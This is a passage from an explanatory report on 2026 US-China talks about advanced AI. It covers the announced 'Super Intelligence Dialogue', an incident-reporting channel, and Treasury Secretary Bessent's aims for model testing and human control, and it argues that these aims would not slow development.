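The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one says "AI" and the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The governments planned their next exchange for November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue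 with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his aims for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. ChinaTechNews reports that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and that he said their dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI.

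Bessent's agenda is therefore a poor test of whether China would slow down if the United States did. Its incident channel could still reduce the danger that one government mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack, which researchers at Tsinghua had warned about. But the channel depends on each government knowing about its own accidents and being willing to report them.
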